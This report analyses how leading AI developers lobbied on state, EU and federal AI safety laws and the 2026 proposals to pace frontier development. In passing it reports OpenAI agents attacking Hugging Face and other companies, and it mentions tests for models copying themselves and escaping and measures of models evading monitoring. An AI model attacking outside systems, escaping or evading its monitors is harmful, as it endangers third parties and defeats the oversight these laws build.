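California's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, mostly avoided the problem because it lets developers decide what goes into the frameworks they publish. This is close to the first half of what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. In August 2025, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI wanted to avoid proving the same thing to several governments. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a path to harmonization with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

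In Europe, the companies had to decide whether to sign a finished text. The EU code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which asks developers of the most powerful models for a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Google signed despite worrying that the code and the AI Act might slow Europe down, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

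xAI's choice is the most informative of these, because it separated the chapters. A regulator can infer that copyright and transparency bothered xAI more than safety planning did. Meta's refusal can't be broken down in the same way, and neither can the four full signatures, since a company that disliked one chapter may have signed to get the legal benefits of the whole.

### Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

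The argument over incident reporting has mainly been about deadlines. Anthropic wanted 15 days in SB 1047 because, in its experience, a 72-hour deadline would distract the people handling the incident. This is plausible, since an AI company may need days to find out whether a model misbehaved or a user tricked it. But a regulator may need to warn other companies before the same thing happens to them. European law gives companies 72 hours to notify authorities of a personal data breach and lets them supply missing details later. A similar rule for AI incidents would meet much of Anthropic's concern.

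SB 53 set a 15-day deadline, shortened to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, both set 72 hours, and SB 315 also has a 24-hour rule for the most urgent cases. Anthropic had objected to a 72-hour deadline in 2024, but only among its miscellaneous issues, and it supported the Illinois bill. Dropping the 72-hour deadline was therefore not a condition of its support.

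Developers' positions on whistleblower protection are harder to determine because most companies avoided the subject. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about SB 1047's whistleblower clauses in their long letters. Google declined to comment on the clauses, and OpenAI pointed to a statement that its own policy protects employees who raise concerns. These companies may have had no objection, or they may have expected a public objection to look bad, especially soon after OpenAI was criticized for making departing staff sign nondisparagement agreements.

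Anthropic did object in writing. It accepted protection for employees who report that a company has lied about its safety plan or failed to follow it, but it feared that the broader wording would encourage spurious reports that leaked trade secrets or disrupted companies over matters barely related to catastrophe. It also noted that the rules for contractors could cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors.

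Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who helped add the protections, replied that they should cover more than the known risks, because AI systems may cause harms nobody can yet predict. As an example, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who later testified in New York, said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in violation of internal safety rules. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

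Anthropic's narrower wording would probably have covered that case if a published plan included the approval rule, but not otherwise. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, took a middle course by protecting employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks.

### Outside audits

Audits have divided the industry most clearly. SB 1047 would have required an annual audit, and Anthropic was uneasy about the state's control over auditors, although it also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. Wiener removed an audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before Anthropic endorsed that bill. The outcome in New York is less clear. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state removed the audit clause from the RAISE Act during negotiations, but WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate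 Risks* (2026) says New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making the state the first to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, OpenAI praised the bill's clear expectations on safety and accountability, and Anthropic said it would formalize several practices that leading laboratories already follow.

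The opposition came from trade associations. NetChoice, whose members have included Google and Meta, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the audit duty is impossible to meet. It said there are no recognized standards for auditing the safety of frontier models, no certified auditors and no established methods, yet a company could face penalties of up to $3 million. It also argued that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". TechNet, another industry group, worried that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions.

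NYU Stern replies that the 2028 start gives auditors time to develop methods, and that the law will create demand for them. It also points out that the auditor only has to check whether a developer follows its own published framework, not decide whether the model is safe. This answers much of the objection about missing safety standards. It doesn't solve the problem of vague frameworks, though, and NYU Stern acknowledges that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". In a dispute over such a promise, a developer could reply that its framework was ambiguous, as OpenAI did to the Midas Project.

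The audit in SB 315 is easier for developers to accept because it checks their work against their own rules. In the article that WTTW News republished, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge the risk itself and whether a model is ready for release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 does not show that they would accept this. They have accepted an audit against their own rules, which is much less than the validation in New York City's draft.

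### Shutdown requirements and pre-release approval

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI criticized the shutdown clause in its letters on SB 1047. By then the duty was fairly light. A developer had to be able to stop training and shut down the models and modified copies that it controlled. Meta, for example, would not have had to switch off copies of its models that others had downloaded to their own computers, which it has no means of doing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) did object to the clause, but it funds AI companies and isn't itself a developer as the bill defines the term.

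Microsoft had proposed something similar in 2023, when it called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure. So there is little sign that large developers would oppose a requirement to be able to shut down their own systems. They might oppose letting a government order a shutdown. The California, New York and Illinois laws don't settle the question, because none requires a shutdown capability.

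Pre-release approval has provoked more resistance, and OpenAI has changed its position on it. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency for the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, and Microsoft made a similar proposal that month. Google preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors, because a bank regulator would understand lending better than a general AI agency would. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous because the United States would lose its lead.

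The developers' best argument against requiring approval is that it is slow. If a review takes six months and a new model appears every three, the authority will always be examining an outdated model, and customers will have to wait for safer models as well as more capable ones. Supporters of approval can reply that fines and lawsuits come too late if a model helps someone make a weapon, especially if anyone can download it.

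SB 1047 took an intermediate position. It banned unreasonably risky releases but did not require approval. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized that bill as too broad and worried that smaller companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. The sponsors replied that it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the amended law.

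Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft or cars, might make sense in as little as two or three years. The two-year mark came in August 2026, so a legislator could reasonably ask Anthropic which prescriptive rules it thinks make sense now.

### Liability

Meta objected to SB 1047 mainly because developers could be held liable for other people's misuse of their models. Its letter complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", according to Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*. Meta lets anyone modify its Llama models, and it argued that this risk would stop developers from releasing models openly, which would hurt researchers and the startups that depend on free models.

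The text of the bill partly supports this argument. Someone who fine-tuned a Llama model for less than $10 million would not have legally become its developer, so Meta would have kept its duties for that version. Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million. In a letter, a trade coalition complained that the August amendments had not fixed this problem and that the bill would rule out open releases of large models (CCIA, 2024).

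The bill did exclude harms that relied on information an ordinary person could get elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Meta would also have been at fault only if it had failed to take reasonable care. A court would have had to decide whether Meta should have foreseen that strangers would strip out the safeguards, and for a popular open model it probably should have.

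Both sides compared AI with cars. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill would be like blaming a carmaker for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, compared a harmful model to a car with a failed seat belt. Anthropic compared AI with a laptop instead. A court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker could not have prevented them, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. This argument supports liability for closed models better than for open ones, because users who have the whole model can remove its refusals much more easily.

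Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which cosponsored SB 1047, told The Markup that companies resisted because "liability is alien to tech" and they were afraid of having to meet the standards that apply to nearly every other product.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. It would protect developers of frontier models from liability for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm done with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reports.

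Fernandez exaggerated, since reckless developers would remain liable. There is also a serious case for some kind of shield, because careful developers might find no insurer willing to cover a billion-dollar catastrophe they could not have foreseen, and a legal limit could keep them in business. But SB 3444 sets the limit oddly, because a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages to the families of 20 victims and nothing to the families of 200. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would instead have added liability when a catastrophe exposed a poor safety plan.

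### Preemption of state rules

Most developers would rather have one national rulebook than 50 state ones. OpenAI made this its main argument against SB 1047, and in 2025 both OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. If states define a "frontier model" or an "incident" differently, a company may have to file several reports on the same event without making anyone safer.

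Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. Amodei called it too blunt because AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze and Congress had no federal standard to replace the state laws. He wanted a national transparency rule instead. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic has also said that the federal government might ideally handle national security risks, so it disagrees with OpenAI mainly about what should happen while Congress does not act.

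The sponsors of state laws have mostly agreed that a federal law would be better. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians he called captive to special interests that profit from having no regulation. Wiener pointed out in 2024 that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress, and that technology companies threatened to leave the state over that law but stayed.

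OpenAI later took a position between the two. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. By lawmakers' estimates, the three states have about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that these states have now effectively set a national compliance standard. OpenAI's willingness to accept matching state laws suggests that its complaint about a patchwork was sincere.

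### What drew the most resistance, and what had changed by December 2026

Developers have fought hardest against rules that let someone else decide whether they have been careful enough. The decision might fall to a court hearing a liability case, an official approving a release, or an agency setting the standard for a safety plan. Developers have objected much less to duties to publish, report or keep records. Rewording a duty can also change how strongly they oppose it, as happened with audits when Illinois tied them to a developer's own framework.

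The companies' objections differ in ways that fit their businesses. Meta's objections to SB 1047 centered on open models, which it could not control after release. OpenAI cared most about which government made the rules, and Anthropic about how much the rules prescribed. xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU code but not the copyright chapter, and Musk's support for SB 1047 also suggests that safety duties were not xAI's main worry. Google and Microsoft are harder to place because both signed the whole EU code, and their public arguments against SB 1047 were mostly about its general effect on innovation.

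By December 2026, OpenAI had changed its position the most, from opposing a state safety law on principle to supporting one with annual audits. Anthropic had gone from qualified approval of SB 1047 to supporting three state laws, two of which included the 72-hour deadline it had tried to lengthen. Meta had shifted slightly by welcoming SB 53.

The laws had also changed. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion in computing could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, plus damages, whereas the maximum first penalty in Illinois is $1 million. The new laws also leave out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. OpenAI may therefore have supported SB 315 while still disliking the same clauses it always had, and no recent bill has tested this.

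Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws now want more than those laws require. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, they ask leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Altman, Musk and Amodei have all said that development needs to slow down, though none of their companies asked California for a slowdown in 2024.

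## What does it show when developers ask to be regulated?

A company that asks for a law to restrict it may believe the public needs the law. It may also expect the law to hurt its competitors more, or hope to head off a stricter one. In the last months of 2026, the heads of leading AI developers asked for limits on their own work. The limits they asked for, and the terms they attached, are better evidence of their motives than the fact that they asked.

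### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on 12 September for companies to slow the improvement of AI models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access an employee has.
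- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second step depends on those rivals, and Amodei asked for government help with it, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, so they could need an exemption or a law that orders the delay.

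His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is much closer to a bill. It lists five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Lifland (2026) quotes the main terms in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or even a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A significantly more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period.

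In 2024 Anthropic objected to letting California punish inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Its chief executive now wants an authority that can stop a model before it has harmed anyone. Developers have usually resisted this kind of outside judgment most strongly.

Amodei doesn't ask for much in return for supporting regulation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to stay free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also supports three bills meant to restrain China, which would presumably help American developers as well as American security.

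As a first step, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, much less than the 60 days in the rule it recommends. It has also delayed pre-training its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors.

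Lifland, whose organization forecasts AI progress, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the postponement, which sounds like the bigger sacrifice, matters less than the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

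### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for

OpenAI's proposal came in two parts. On 22 November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He suggested that developers commit to not crossing a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

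OpenAI followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The paper calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to the same.

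That is a big change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult and might take a global surveillance regime. But the new proposal has few terms that a legislator could use. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. OpenAI also argues for shared rules on the ground that cautious developers would fall behind without them.

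Of the three companies, Google DeepMind committed itself to the least. Its chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) groups this with the other two statements as a plea for strict limits. That is generous to Google, because the statement it reports contains no limit. The statement also includes no request for anything in return, but Google had little to bargain with because it had offered nothing.

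### Why a sincere developer might wait for its rivals

Much of what the companies offered depends on what others do, which is easy to mistake for bad faith. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would each get 3 points if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would get 0 and its rival would get 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Both would therefore support a law that made them slow down, even though neither would slow down alone.

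A developer in this position can sincerely want the law while doing what it would forbid. But competitive pressure excuses a developer only for not taking steps that would make it fall behind its rivals, not for refusing steps such as admitting evaluators or publishing safety records, which would set it back relatively little whether or not rivals did the same.

### Kaplan's objection to perplexity

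Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. His reply is a good example of how a developer should object to a guardrail.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Loss is the average penalty for its mistakes, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as it would be between two equally likely choices. The loss is then the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

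Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would pass through Pachocki's whole range in under seven weeks, so a limit set even slightly too low could take effect too late.

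Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss does not capture what a model learns in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to teach it to solve problems and write code. His figures compare four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score of general capability, as given in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

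| Comparison | Pre-training loss | Capability scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5's is lower | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

The second drawback Kaplan sees is that developers could cheat by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, which would keep them within the limit with almost no downside. The third is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would keep loss as one measure and also measure capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

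Lawmakers can test this objection. The capability score is Anthropic's own, but anyone with access to the models can compare them on a public benchmark. OpenAI's data also support Kaplan's main point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pre-training loss, though GPT-5.2 could do far more.

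Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of one in four. The perplexity is 4 if the word is a single token, but 2 if it is two tokens, each with a probability of one half, although the model has predicted the word equally well. A common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first. But Kaplan doesn't rely on this argument, and his comparison of OpenAI's models would be just as strong if a company with no stake had made it.

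### The sceptics

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has been the most prominent critic. In September he told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would displace product liability. After Amodei's second essay, he called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models can't.

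Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it, and a startup with $40 million spends half. But Amodei's requirements are for frontier companies. If Congress sets the threshold as high as SB 1047's $100 million in training costs, most startups would pay nothing. The capture argument is much stronger against a law with a low threshold, so lawmakers should check the threshold before they judge a developer's motive for asking to be regulated.

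Sacks's complaint about liability does not fit Amodei's November proposal well, because Amodei would keep liability in full. Sacks and Amodei still disagree about whether liability is enough. Senator Josh Hawley argued that it might be at the May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency. He said that agencies tend to end up under the influence of the industries they regulate, so Congress could instead let people harmed by AI sue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, replied that existing laws predated AI and left gaps, and that lawsuits would enrich many lawyers but be too slow for much of what mattered, though Hawley asked whether he really thought courts were slower than Congress.

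It was a fair question, and more than three years later Congress still hasn't passed a general AI safety law. But Marcus is right about the worst cases, where damages come too late. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove carelessness. That may show how well liability can restrain developers in ordinary cases.

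Other sceptics doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei first asked for pacing, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

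A rule that makes every developer wait 90 days between generations would benefit the leader, who would stay ahead. A fixed ceiling on capability would hurt the leader, who would reach it first and have to stop while the others caught up. Anthropic's most specific proposal is a waiting period and OpenAI's is a ceiling, which fits Karpf's view of who was winning. It fits only loosely, however, because Amodei would also let the government block a model outright.

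### Why companies support laws that restrict them

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described one motive in 1983, in an article called *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a rule adds $1 per customer to a large firm's costs and $3 to a small rival's. If the market price then rises by $2, the large firm earns $1 more per customer than before, even though its own costs have risen.

Such a firm rarely has to make the public argument alone. The same year, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained why, using laws against Sunday alcohol sales as an example. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sell illegally, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought regulation was most likely to last when both kinds of supporter wanted it.

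An AI company can support regulation out of both conviction and self-interest. Some of Anthropic's staff may want embedded evaluators because they fear losing control of AI, while others notice that the evaluators would be a greater burden on a weaker rival. A lawmaker can't separate these motives by asking the chief executive about them, and may not need to. Yandle's bootleggers want liquor shops shut on Sunday but would fight a law that cracked down on illegal sales instead, so what they say about the alternatives reveals their motive.

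Companies also back laws they dislike. Some prominent executives supported the Social Security Act of 1935, and some scholars took that as a sign that employers wanted social insurance. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson replied in 2002 that the Depression had weakened business politically and made some law look very likely, so the executives were trying to get a version they could accept.

Suppose a strict law would cost a company 9, a mild law would cost it 3, and no law would cost it nothing. If the company blocks the mild law, the strict one passes with probability *p*, for an expected cost of 9*p*. Supporting the mild law, at a cost of 3, is cheaper whenever *p* is above one third. If the chance of a strict law rises from 20% to 50%, the company switches from opposing the mild law to supporting it, even though each law would cost it the same as before.

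David Broockman (2012) studied business support for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and argued that some of it was sincere. Companies could have their own financial reasons for wanting the government to take over the cost of that insurance. The dispute is hard to settle because companies that want a policy can say the same things as companies that feel they have no choice but to support it.

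The timing of the AI companies' statements gives a little evidence about why they asked for regulation. Hacker and Pierson's explanation fits Amodei's first essay poorly, because the essay came out seven weeks before the midterm elections, when Republicans still controlled Congress and a strict federal law looked unlikely. The explanation fits the statements of 30 November better, because Democrats had won both chambers by then. Even so, President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and OpenAI had been under pressure from its own security incidents since July.

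### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, had fought FDA control in the 1990s, but it later spent years publicly asking for regulation and supported the law. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, which opponents nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

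The nickname had some basis, because Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States and limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader. The law also favoured established brands by requiring FDA clearance for new products but exempting those already on sale in February 2007. The FDA could not ban cigarettes altogether or require zero nicotine.

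Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents in 2005. They concluded that it wanted regulation to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price and political influence, and to improve its position in lawsuits. The company seems to have sincerely wanted the law, for reasons that had little to do with smokers' health.

Yet the law also made changes that health campaigners had sought for years. It banned fruit and candy flavours in cigarettes, ended labels such as "light" and "mild", and left smokers' right to sue intact. Major health groups supported it. Others thought too much had been conceded to win the company's support, especially since the law did not ban menthol, the most popular flavour. Rejecting the bill because Philip Morris liked it would have meant losing these gains, but legislators still had reason to look closely at the 2007 cutoff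 rather than trust the company.

### Signs of sincere support

A company that keeps asking for a law after the threat of a stricter one has faded probably does want it, but Philip Morris would have passed that test too, so persistence doesn't show why a company wants a law. To find out, a committee can offer the company a version without the private advantage. It could ask Anthropic to support the waiting period with an exemption for developers well behind the leaders, or ask OpenAI to support a ceiling without an antitrust waiver. A company that cares mainly about safety might still object that a trailing developer could soon become dangerous, but it should then be able to say at what level of capability the exemption ought to end.

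How a company acts when it can't blame its rivals is another sign of whether it is sincere. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures while admitting that they help competitors, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in response. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These disclosures are modest evidence of sincerity because they put the company that makes them at some disadvantage. The 14-day wait is similar evidence, but a company that recommends at least 60 days to everyone else should explain why it chose 14 and what would make it wait longer.

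Congress could also ask each company where its own next model would fall under the rule it proposes. OpenAI, for example, has measured the perplexity of an unreleased internal model. If that model is already at OpenAI's proposed first limit, the company is offering to stop there, but if the limit is well beyond the model, it would not restrict OpenAI for now, and the company's support for it is weak evidence that it is willing to be restricted.

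## Do developers do what they tell lawmakers?

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI. Lawmakers can now compare what developers said with more than three years of conduct. Developers have usually kept promises that were easy to keep or good for business, but they have delayed, reinterpreted or rewritten several of the harder ones, sometimes for defensible reasons.

### Altman on approval before release

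At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. The first choice of OpenAI's Sam Altman was "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

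Five weeks later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and preferred a requirement to label such material. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

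The paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks. OpenAI wrote it eight months before the testimony and told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views. A company can also support licensing for models far more powerful than GPT-3 and think GPT-3 doesn't belong in a category meant for things like hiring software.

Altman's remarks in London on 24 May 2023 are harder to reconcile with his testimony, because he made them only eight days later. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. He could support regulation and still oppose a particular clause, and he had specific complaints about how the draft might classify GPT-4. But the European draft was close to becoming law and the American licensing agency was only an idea, so his reaction to the draft is better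 evidence of what OpenAI would accept.

By May 2025 Altman had dropped the idea of licensing. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The Washington Post described the remark as being about government approval. The difference matters because OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before release, and a company can keep that promise while opposing a requirement for government approval. Altman was also unenthusiastic about a milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful."

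The test Altman proposed in 2023 does not support this change, because it tied licensing to what models could do, and they could do much more by 2025. He could point to other developments, such as stronger competition from China, which came up repeatedly at the hearing. The politics had changed too. Kennedy had invited him to propose rules in 2023, but the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the 2025 hearing by attacking President Biden's plans for audits and risk assessments, and complained that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism". Altman went on to ask for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

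In November 2026, Altman asked for limits on superintelligence. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies and the public was alarmed, so both the evidence and public opinion favored regulation. His position in 2025 is more useful for judging him, because the technical case for licensing was growing while political demand for it had collapsed, and his position followed the political demand.

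### What lobbying reports leave out

Companies that lobby Congress must report every quarter how much they spent, which bills and issues they lobbied on, and which parts of the government they contacted. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024, though much of that was for lobbying on older subjects such as privacy and competition law.

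These reports don't show which side a company took. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts in 2025, although OpenAI wanted Congress to override state AI laws and Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on them. Colorado requires lobbyists to report whether they support, oppose or are only monitoring a bill, and Congress could add the same question to its form. The federal reports also omit state lobbying, so they would not have helped a California legislator find out who was working against SB 1047.

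Trade associations make it even harder to trace a position to a company. A developer can praise a bill in its own name while paying dues to an association that is trying to defeat it. The association reports its total spending, but not which members wanted the campaign. A committee can read the association's testimony aloud at a hearing and ask each member company whether it agrees.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

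Campaign spending shows more clearly who is on which side. The table lists the sums that the main groups and their funders had disclosed by February 2026. The final totals are probably higher.

| Funder | Group | Amount | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | $125 million raised | A light national framework in place of separate state laws |
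| Meta | Several groups working on state races | $65 million | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | AI safeguards, and no preemption without strong federal rules |

Anthropic's donation fits its public opposition to the ten-year ban and is good evidence that the company wanted some regulation. But $20 million is not much for a company of its size, and the donation doesn't show which duties Anthropic would accept.

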